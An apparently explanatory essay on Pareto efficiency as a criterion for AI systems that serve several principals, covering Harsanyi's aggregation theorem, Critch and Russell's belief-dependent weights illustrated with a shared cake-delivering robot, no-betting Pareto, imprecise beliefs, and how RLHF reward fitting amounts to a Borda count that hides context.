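# Pareto efficiency as a criterion for AI systems that serve several people

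## What does Pareto efficiency require, and what does Harsanyi's theorem add?

Pareto efficiency is a standard from welfare economics for decisions that affect several people. An option is Pareto-efficient (many papers write "Pareto-optimal") when no available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. The standard matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many AI systems act for more than one person or learn from the judgments of many. A scheduling assistant books meetings for a whole team, and developers train chatbots on ratings from large groups of people who often disagree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that in such cases alignment, or making AI systems respect human preferences, becomes a problem of social choice. Social choice is the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

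In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify these arrangements by the number of humans, then the number of AI systems. One person delegating to one system is single/single, and one person delegating to several systems is single/multi. Several people sharing one system is multi/single, and several people using several systems is multi/multi. A company can count as a single human if it is organised well enough to act as one. Critch and Krueger doubt that single/single delegation to a powerful system would stay single/single for long, because outsiders would want a share of the control, the creators might disagree about how to use the system, and selling copies would be profitable.

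The people or institutions on whose behalf an AI system acts are its principals. Giving each principal a separate AI might look like a way to avoid trading their wishes off against each other, but it does not guarantee a good result for any of them. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma to make the point. Two AIs each choose between actions A and B, and each cell below gives the payoff to the first principal and then to the second. (The original payoffs contain a small number x, which is 0.2 here.)

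| | Second AI plays A | Second AI plays B |
|---|---|---|
| First AI plays A | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| First AI plays B | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each AI gets a higher payoff for its own principal by playing B, whatever the other AI does. Both AIs therefore play B, and each principal gets 0.1 when 0.9 was available. Neither AI disobeyed or miscalculated. As x shrinks, the loss grows to almost the whole range of payoffs.

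Sourbut and colleagues also prove that if each AI has exactly its principal's preferences, and the AIs cooperate well enough to maximize the total of their own utilities, the outcome is Pareto-efficient for the principals. It may not maximize the principals' total utility, because the AIs' utility scales may give one principal more weight than another.

### A partial ranking

The Pareto condition comes in a weak and a strong form. Weak Pareto, also known as unanimity, requires the collective ranking to place A above B whenever everyone strictly prefers A to B. Strong Pareto requires the collective ranking to place A at least as high as B whenever everyone finds A at least as good, and strictly higher if at least one person also strictly prefers A. Suppose A gives two people utilities of 5 and 6, while B gives them 5 and 5. Strong Pareto requires ranking A above B, but weak Pareto does not,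 because the first person is indifferent.

Suppose a system can follow any of four policies, where a policy is a rule that sets the system's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. For its two principals, the policies yield utilities of (9, 1), (6, 6), (1, 9) and (5, 5). The last is inefficient, since (6, 6) is better for both. The other three are efficient and make up the Pareto frontier. The condition does not rank those three against each other. It does not even rank (9, 1) above the inefficient (5, 5), because the second principal would get 1 instead of 5.

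Pareto efficiency does not depend on how benefits are distributed. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example from the economist David Pearce. Under one option, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of a curable illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If these are the only options, both are Pareto-efficient.

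Respect for unanimity can also conflict with individual rights. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule for choosing can, for every possible set of preferences, both respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say on some matter private to each. In Sen's example, a prude and a lewd neighbour would both rather the prude read a racy novel than the neighbour read it, yet if each decides only about their own reading, the neighbour reads it and the prude does not. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that a learned reward model scores highly. Mishra concludes that a democratic version of RLHF can guarantee the protected preferences of at most one rater. This limit applies to guarantees that must hold for every possible set of preferences, so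 a given group of raters may never run into it. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* also identifies differences between social choice and RLHF that keep well-known social choice theorems from carrying over directly.

Most of what an AI system does has uncertain results, so the condition has to cover gambles too. Ex ante Pareto applies it to each person's expected utility, calculated from that person's own beliefs about the odds before the outcome is known.

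### Harsanyi's theorem

On its own, then, the Pareto condition decides very little. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, found that it becomes far more restrictive once everyone involved treats risk consistently. In the setting of a collective chooser, which might be a government or an AI system, the premises are these:

- Every person maximises expected utility. Among gambles, they prefer the one with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.
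- The collective chooser also maximises expected utility, with some utility function of its own.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities (with differing beliefs, a fixed weighted sum can fail).
- Ex ante Pareto holds.

The first two premises rest on axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The most contested axiom is independence, which requires someone who prefers gamble p to gamble q to still prefer p when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Anyone who obeys the axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The axioms determine that function except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

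From these premises it follows that the collective utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x) + constant

Here x is an outcome, Uᵢ is person i's utility function and wᵢ is that person's weight. The signs of the weights depend on which Pareto condition is assumed. If the chooser only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, some weights can be negative. Unanimity yields weights that are zero or positive, and not all zero. Strong Pareto, which Greaves adopts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, makes all the weights positive.

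The weights also have to stay the same across outcomes. A commenter on the forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives an example. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15. Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both prefer the breast cancer cure. Suppose a planner counts Bob double on prostate cancer because it mostly affects men, and Alice double on breast cancer because it mostly affects women. The prostate cancer cure now scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure scores 30 + 150 = 180, so the planner reverses a preference that both people share. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) makes the same point for reinforcement learning, where one set of weights has to apply in every state and under every policy.

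The proof is mostly geometric. With a finite list of outcomes, a utility function is a list of numbers, one per outcome, and so a point in space. The weighted sums of the individual utility functions, with weights of zero or more and any constant added, form a convex cone. If the collective utility function lay outside this cone, then by the separating hyperplane theorem a flat surface would pass between the two. That surface supplies one coefficient per outcome. Multiplying a utility function's values by these coefficients and adding the results would give a total that is zero or more for every person but negative for the collective chooser.

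Because the cone contains every constant, positive and negative, the coefficients must add up to zero, so they can serve as changes in probability. If we start from a lottery in which all outcomes are equally likely and shift a little probability between outcomes in proportion to the coefficients, no person's expected utility falls, but the collective chooser's does. If we also shift a still smaller amount of probability from some outcome to another that everyone prefers, every person's expected utility rises, while the chooser's remains lower than at the start. This contradicts unanimity, so the collective utility function must be in the cone and is therefore a weighted sum. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, use a separation argument of this kind to prove a more general theorem, which also requires at least one pair of outcomes that everyone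 ranks the same way.

A system that maximises the expected minimum utility, to protect whoever ends up worse off, can choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose option X is a fair coin flip between utilities (10, 0) and (0, 10) for two people, and option Y gives them (4, 4) for certain. Each person expects 5 from X and 4 from Y, so both prefer X. Any weighted sum with positive weights also ranks X higher, because X scores 5(w₁ + w₂) and Y scores 4(w₁ + w₂). But the system picks Y, because the expected minimum is 4 under Y and 0 under X, where someone always gets 0.

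This system maximises expected utility, with the minimum as its utility function, so the premise it breaks is ex ante Pareto. Its designer might accept that, because X is certain to end in inequality and, as Greaves notes, anyone who thinks equality of well-being is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. But the designer cannot keep the minimum rule and also promise never to overrule a unanimous preference.

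*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that even when the Pareto condition only nearly holds, the collective utility function is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. This matters for trained systems, which are unlikely to satisfy any axiom exactly.

### The theorem in AI alignment

Some writers on alignment used the theorem to argue about what an advanced AI should maximise. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applied it to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on humanity's idealised wishes. The post assumes that every person and the AI obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the AI respects unanimity, and that there is at least one pair of options everyone ranks the same way. Under these assumptions, an AI that maximises anything other than a weighted sum of people's utilities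 could make a choice that is worse for everyone.

The post's author mainly argues against adding a separate term for equality. The author holds that equality is good because people are averse to risk, and that the individual utility functions already include this aversion, so an extra term would only create cases like option Y. One could require the AI to follow any unanimous preference and otherwise pursue equality, but the author replies in the comments that such an AI would no longer satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

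Commenters thought the post oversold its case. Someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can say which premise they reject, and it was easy to miss that this argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Without that assumption, people (or the AI) would have an incentive to create, remove or alter other people to shift the sum in their favour.

The argument also appears outside forums. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that alignment researchers who want an AI to follow humanity's aggregate preferences usually appeal to Harsanyi. Critch and Krueger cite Harsanyi's weighting as one possible way to handle disagreements among the people who oversee a shared system.

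### Objections and replies

The theorem does not supply the weights. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten does not change the preferences they represent, so the formula works equally well if that person's weight is divided by ten. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that no version of the result could guarantee equal weights without first giving the utility scales a meaning of their own. This is a serious gap for an AI designer, because the weights determine who wins whenever people disagree.

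Harsanyi thought that rationality could determine how to weight people's utilities. He considered someone judging a society without knowing who in it they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. An expected-utility maximiser in that position would rank societies by the average of everyone's utilities, which gives each person equal weight. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi as claiming that this needs no additional ethical postulates. That claim seems too strong, because the average makes sense only if one person's utility is comparable with another's, and giving everyone the same chance is itself an ethical choice about impartiality. John Rawls started from a similar position of ignorance and argued that people in it would judge a society by its worst-off position.

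Peitler and Schlag instead add axioms until one set of weights remains. The axioms require the planner to treat people anonymously and restrict what the planner may take into account about other options. The resulting rule sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then adds up the scores. The axioms fix the weights only after someone has decided which options the scale covers. In Pearce's case, if the scale covers only the two options on the menu, an extra toy is worth one point to each of the four healthy children, and survival is worth one point to the fifth, so the toys win by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers conceivable options in which one of the other children dies, an extra toy is worth almost nothing, and the cure wins by nearly 5 points to 4. Peitler and Schlag derive a rule of each kind from slightly different axioms.

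Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the theorem's mathematics but denied that the sum of utilities measures welfare. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function describes how someone chooses between gambles, and it may not describe how well their life goes. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Welfare levels of (25, 0) have a higher total than (9, 9), 25 against 18, but a lower sum of utilities, 5 against 6. A system that maximised the sum of utilities would therefore not be maximising total welfare. Weymark added that the sum is partly an artefact of notation. If we square everyone's utility numbers, they still put each person's options in the same order, but the collective ranking is no longer based on a plain sum of them.

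Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a formal reply. They begin with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and has no view yet about gambles. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. If people's interests are diverse enough, this is possible only if each person's welfare equals their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, up to the choice of zero and unit. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must then also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. In the square-root case above, no such extension exists. A critic can still reject the assumption that the utilitarian's ranking extends to gambles in this way, and the reply does not show that the weights must be equal.

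Greaves thinks the dispute is largely about words. Before decision theory, terms such as "well-being" did not refer to one exact numerical scale, so there was no precise quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that a broadly similar defence by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still finds the defence inadequate on normative grounds.

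The objection seems to matter for some uses of the theorem in AI and not for others. A designer who only wants to respect people's preferences about gambles can use the theorem without making any claim about welfare, but one who says that the system maximises human welfare needs a further argument, especially when the data are people's answers to narrow questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a hypothetical example in which most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories. Their answers reveal little about whether they think such a model would be good overall.

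In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the collective chooser must maximise expected utility. Suppose two people have an equal claim to something only one of them can have. Giving it to either would be equally good, but many people would rather toss a coin, because that gives both a fair chance. An expected-utility maximiser cannot have that preference, because the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two results and cannot exceed both. With equal weights, the chooser would be indifferent and might toss a coin to break the tie. But if one person would gain 10.1 and the other 10, the chooser would maximise the sum by giving the good to the first person every time.

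The comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* contain a more extreme version. One party gets a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other cares about staples in the same way. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither party worse off in expectation than fighting would cannot simply choose paperclips or staples. A 50/50 lottery between the two would satisfy both parties, but preferring that lottery to both of its possible outcomes violates the axioms.

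A defender of Harsanyi in the thread proposes tossing the coin before the AI is built. The parties first agree on a point on the Pareto frontier, here a 50% chance each, and then toss the coin to decide which expected-utility maximiser to build. Both get the odds they agreed to, and the finished AI satisfies the axioms. Another commenter grants that this works technically but finds it unsatisfying, because the parties have to pick the odds themselves and the resulting AI does not represent their joint preferences. In the example, it would fill the universe with either paperclips or staples, and the only fairness would be in the parties' earlier agreement.

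## What is efficient when the principals hold different beliefs?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, but people who share an AI system will often disagree about the facts. Two companies might agree on how much each would gain from a successful product but disagree about whether anyone will buy it. Ex ante Pareto still applies, since each company can calculate an expected utility from its own beliefs. However, maximising a sum of their utilities with fixed weights no longer guarantees an efficient policy.

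Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what must replace the fixed weights. In their setup, each principal has a utility function and a model of the world, which gives probabilities for how the world will respond to the system's actions and for what the system will observe. The principals can disagree about all of this, as long as they agree on which actions and observations are possible and how many steps the system will run for. They choose one policy before the system starts, and each principal judges it by their expected utility under their own beliefs.

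### A bet about a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to receive a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or give them half each. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice, who thinks red has probability 0.9, expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also expects 27, because he thinks green has probability 0.9. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour with the cake as the stake, so always splitting is inefficient.

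No fixed weighting of their utilities produces this policy. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. So whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets all of it if r is above 2/3, Bob gets all of it if r is below 1/3, and they split it if r is in between. At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice score the same, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But Bob would then never get more than half, so he could not expect more than 20. Likewise, Alice could not expect more than 20 if r were exactly 1/3.

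### How the weights have to change

By Critch and Russell's main theorem, a policy is efficient if and only if, for some initial weights w₁ and w₂, every action maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂]

Here P₁ is the probability that the first principal's model assigned to everything the system has observed, given the system's actions. E₁[U₁] is the first principal's expected utility from this point on, calculated from that principal's own beliefs. The second principal's terms are defined the same way, and the theorem extends to any number of principals. It does not determine the initial weights, which the principals have to bargain over.

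The proof starts with the system's ability to choose at random between two policies before it acts, which lets it achieve any weighted average of their expected utilities. If we plot every attainable pair of expected utilities, with Alice's on one axis and Bob's on the other, the points therefore form a convex shape. Efficient policies lie on its outer edge, and each of them maximises some weighted sum of the two expectations.

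Critch and Russell then build an imaginary decision problem in which that weighted sum is the expected utility of a single agent. A hidden coin lands on "Alice" with probability w₁ and on "Bob" with probability w₂. The world then works as the person named by the coin believes, and only that person's utility counts. The efficient policies for Alice and Bob are exactly the optimal policies for this problem.

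An agent facing the imaginary problem would use its observations to infer how the coin had landed. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of "Alice" is proportional to w₁ times the probability that Alice's model assigned to those observations. These updated probabilities are the weights in the theorem.

Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The robot now gives Alice the whole cake, whereas with equal weights it would have split it:

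| Robot's choice after seeing red | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 3 |

How much the weights change depends on how much the principals disagree. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, the weights would become 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split the cake. The bet would then be worth only 18 to each of them, which is less than splitting. Harsanyi's weighted sum is the special case in which they have the same beliefs. Both weights are then multiplied by the same number after every observation, so their ratio never changes.

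Critch (2017) calls the result a little counterintuitive in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of this work. Systems normally rely more on whichever model predicts better, but here the better forecaster's wishes also count for more, even though being right about the colour of a cake does not make anyone more deserving of it. If a principal is completely certain of something that turns out to be false, their weight falls permanently to zero.

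### What the principals have to accept

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the principals know each other's beliefs, have already taken them into account, and still disagree. If Alice finds out that Bob has seen the bakery's order book, she should probably change her forecast instead of betting against him. Critch suggests that she might even give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows. He also warns that principals could have incentives to misreport their beliefs.

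The system needs a full memory, because each action may depend on everything it has seen and done. The principals must also be willing to uphold the agreement after one of them has lost, as Critch and Russell acknowledge. Bob accepts the bet before the cake arrives, but once he can see that it is red, he would rather have half of it than nothing. Critch and Russell also leave out of their model any control that the principals keep over the system after launch, but they say future work should include it.

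Critch mainly wanted to prevent an arms race. If two countries cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do, each may build its own, and the competition would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. A shared system is more attractive if each side expects 27 from it instead of 20. Critch and Russell expect the same to hold for more ordinary products, such as office software that a team controls or household robots that a family shares.

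*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a small system of this kind. Its agent moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that it slips on 20% of its moves. The paper uses the weak sense of efficiency, in which a policy is efficient if no other policy is better for everyone. This makes the "if and only if" exact, because a policy that gives someone zero weight may leave room to help that person without making anyone else worse off.

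In the first run, the agent never slipped. It set off towards goal 2, but each successful move was evidence for Principal 1's model, and after eight moves the agent turned towards goal 1. Principal 2's model gives eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, while Principal 1's model gives them 100%, so Principal 2's weight relative to Principal 1's had fallen to about a sixth of its initial value. In the second run, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

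Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each point in a run, since a principal who expects nothing more from the system may be tempted to stop cooperating. They simulated the rest of the journey 100 times from each point, using the loser's own model of the lake. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned and then dropped sharply, while Principal 1's collapsed after the first slip. The experiment confirms that the agent settles bets as the theorem predicts. It did not test whether real principals would accept losing a bet, and the sudden drops give some reason to doubt that they would.

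*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* raises a different worry. If the system knows more than its principals, the bargain is socially suboptimal because the policy still relies on their beliefs. Suppose the robot has reliable data showing that half of the bakery's cakes are red. At those odds, the bet is worth 15 to each principal, while splitting is worth 20. The paper concludes that people should put effort into reconciling the principals' probabilities.

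### Agreement for contradictory reasons

A planner who gives Alice and Bob equal weights and uses a single probability for red scores the bet at 15, whatever that probability is, because one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Splitting scores 20, so the planner chooses to split even though Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, showed that this conflict is general. Nakamura (2026) summarises their results in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* If people's beliefs differ, a planner who maximises expected utility and obeys the Pareto condition has to treat one person as a dictator and follow that person's preferences.

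Critch and Russell's robot avoids this result because its probability for red depends on who would get the cake. With equal initial weights, it treats red as nine times as likely as green when it considers giving the cake to Alice, and green as nine times as likely as red when it considers giving it to Bob.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue against the Pareto condition itself. In their example, two men have agreed to a duel, but either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1, so both prefer to fight. But they cannot both be right. Under any shared belief about who will win, their expected utilities add up to −4, so at least one of them would want to call off the duel.

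Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity". The gentlemen disagree about which outcome is best and about which is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues claim that society should not treat the men's agreement as a reason for the duel, but they do not claim that the duel should not take place.

They therefore restrict the Pareto condition to choices between options whose odds everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the planner has to be indifferent too. This is enough to make the planner's utility function a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. More surprisingly, it also makes the planner's probabilities a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to one. (Further conditions stop the weights from being negative.)

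Odds that everyone agrees on constrain the planner's beliefs. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Nobody then minds whether a prize depends on rain or on dry weather, so the planner must not mind either, and must also assign rain a probability of 50%. Gilboa and colleagues extend this reasoning to events that people disagree about.

A planner who gives equal weight to Alice's and Bob's beliefs puts the chance of red at 50%, and one who also gives their utilities equal weight splits the cake. After a run of red cakes, Bayes' rule would shift this planner's forecasts towards Alice's, but her wishes would count for no more than before. This seems to be the main difference from Critch and Russell's system, in which a good forecaster also gains influence over the goals.

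The restricted condition also has a problem, because people can agree on a probability for different reasons. Suppose a prize is in one of four boxes. Alice knows it is not in box 1, Bob knows it is not in box 2, and each considers the other three boxes equally likely. Both say there is a one in three chance that the prize is in box 1 or box 2. If they shared what they know, they would see the chance is zero. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the planner has to respect a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. A planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition could already have pooled the information.

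### Telling bets from other deals

Rejecting every deal between people with different beliefs would be too strict. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give the example of Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but does not want to risk her own money, so she asks Barry, an investor, to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Barry thinks the chance of success is only 30%, but even at those odds the deal is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million to him. The deal does not depend on their disagreement, because both would still want to go ahead if Barry shared Agnes's optimism.

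Gilboa and colleagues use this to define a weaker version of Pareto dominance. One option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone whom the choice affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is at least one probability distribution under which all of them would prefer it if they all believed it.

The start-up deal meets the new condition, but the cake bet does not. If both principals gave red the same probability p, the bet would be worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. These add up to 30, so they cannot both be more than 20. The condition rejects some of the comparisons that ordinary Pareto dominance allows, so it leaves more options undominated. Both the bet and the even split therefore count as efficient, and a designer could choose either.

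The test requires knowing people's utilities but not their actual beliefs, so no one can influence the second condition by lying about what they expect. But the test can be too easy to pass. Suppose the betting policy also promises Alice and Bob a whole cake each if the delivery is blue, which both consider impossible. The bet now passes, because they would both prefer it to splitting if they both believed that blue was almost certain. Gilboa and colleagues accept that their definition requires care about which possibilities to include, but they still allow beliefs that nobody holds, because once we know that someone is wrong, we cannot rule out that everyone is.

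*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, in which everyone must gain when the outcome is judged by any one person's beliefs. The cake bet fails this test too, because Bob can expect only 3 by Alice's odds.

One reply is that Alice and Bob each know that the other disagrees and want the bet anyway. If we let people decide what they like, perhaps we should also let them act on what they believe. Gilboa and colleagues do not share this view, but they can imagine someone defending it for people who trade on their own behalf. They cannot imagine anyone defending it for an institution that manages other people's money, such as a pension fund that justifies a poor investment by adopting optimistic beliefs for its members.

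Two governments that negotiate the policy of a shared AI system in detail are a lot like Alice and Bob. Users are more like the pension fund's members if a company's system infers their beliefs and makes bets for them that they never see. The argument from consent seems much weaker for these users.

There is also a practical argument for allowing bets. Suppose two rivals are both overconfident and each expects a race to be worth 25. They would both reject an even split worth 20 but accept a bet that each values at 27. An impartial observer might consider the bet worse than the split and still prefer it to the race.

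### Imprecise beliefs

So far, everyone has had an exact probability for every event. In practice, Alice might only be willing to say that the chance of red is between 60% and 90%. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting definition might be too narrow for people like her.

Vague beliefs may make the impossibility result less of a threat, because they can overlap. In 2016, Eric Danan and colleagues considered people who prefer one option to another only if it is better under every probability they consider possible. The planner can then respect everyone as long as their ranges have some probability in common. If Bob's range is 40% to 70% and the other person's range overlaps it from 60% to 70%, the planner can use any probability in that overlap and give both people positive weight.

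Nakamura shows that this way out applies in fewer cases than it seems to. In his model, people consider some probabilities more plausible than others, instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. He also assumes that for each person there are two outcomes that only that person cares about. A planner who obeys the full Pareto condition must then give someone zero weight, unless there is a probability distribution that everyone considers the most plausible. If Alice's best guess is 62% and Bob's is 60%, the planner has to ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's guess almost as plausible as their own. Since people rarely have exactly the same best guess, an AI system that serves many people could hardly ever satisfy the condition without ignoring someone.

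The results are more positive if the Pareto condition covers only choices where people want the same things but disagree about the facts. Danan and colleagues found that each probability the planner uses must then be a weighted average of probabilities that the individuals consider possible. But the planner can leave out as many of those averages as it likes, so it can appear more certain than anyone it represents. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a condition that prevents this. If nobody considers A at least as good as B, perhaps because some people cannot compare them, the planner must not consider A at least as good either. For every combination of individual beliefs, the planner then has to keep some weighted average of them. If Alice and Bob both think the chance of rain is anywhere from 30% to 70%, the planner has to keep both 30% and 70% and cannot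 use 50% alone.

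## What goes wrong when an AI learns one objective from many people?

The results so far assume that everyone's utility function is known. Chatbot developers do not know these functions. They learn a single objective for everyone from large collections of comparisons, in which annotators saw two responses to a prompt and picked the one they preferred.

In RLHF, the developer fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to people's comparisons of responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores higher.

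The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The developer looks for the rewards that minimise the total of

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

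over all comparisons. If A and B are the only responses and 75% of annotators prefer A, the best fit puts A's reward 1.1 above B's.

This makes sense if there is one correct reward and annotators sometimes make mistakes. But the 75% could also mean that three quarters of annotators firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, and the loss is the same in both cases.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that a developer who pools feedback from diverse people is already aggregating preferences, only in an opaque way. The choice of rule matters, as their example with 23 voters shows:

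| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Under ranked pairs, B wins. Different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the method resolves this cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, A over B.

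### Reward fitting as Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a fitted reward model ranks responses by Borda count if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and the model can give each response any score.

The proof is short. Let p(A, C) be the share of annotators who prefer A to C. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to r(A) is zero, which gives

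Σ σ(r(A) − r(C)) = Σ p(A, C)

where both sums run over every response C other than A. The right-hand side is A's Borda count, up to scale. The left-hand side is what the reward model predicts for it. If we add σ(0) = ½ for comparing A with itself, the left-hand sum covers the same list of responses whichever response A is, and it increases with r(A). So the response with the higher reward must also have the higher Borda count. (If everyone prefers one response to all the others, its best reward is infinite. A small penalty on large rewards fixes this without changing the ranking.)

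Borda count respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers response A to response B, it ranks A above B. Anyone who prefers B to some other response C also prefers A to C, as long as their preferences are consistent, so A does at least as well as B against every other response, and it also beats B.

It has to give something up in return. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that if a rule for ranking three or more options always works, respects unanimity, and ranks any two options only by how people compare those two, then it makes one person a dictator. Under Borda count, the ranking of two responses can depend on a third. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses:

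- A is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and 0 to the other 40%.
- B is worth 3 to 90% of annotators and 1 to the other 10%, all of whom value A at 0.
- C is worth 2 to everyone.

A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and B beats C by 90% to 10%. The win rates add up to 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so B gets the highest fitted reward. Yet most annotators prefer A to B, and A's average utility is 6, compared with 2.8 for B. If C were not in the data, A would come first.

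So the learned reward is generally not an equally weighted sum of utilities of the kind Harsanyi's theorem allows. Borda count depends on how many responses an annotator places below A, not on how much better A is. Another fitting method can't solve this in general, because comparisons don't record how much each annotator gains or loses. Suppose half of the annotators prefer B to A and half prefer A to B. Their comparisons would be the same whether B's supporters gain 3 units of utility from it and the others lose 1, which makes B better on average, or B's supporters gain 1 and the others lose 3, which makes A better.

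Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify when the method works well. If the disagreement behaves like random noise with the same spread for every response, the fitted reward generally ranks responses by their average utility.

### Hidden context

"Distributional Preference Learning" uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. Most of the users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no data on which user made each comparison between answers, so it learns to give information about the grant a low score. This saves most users a slight inconvenience, but low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

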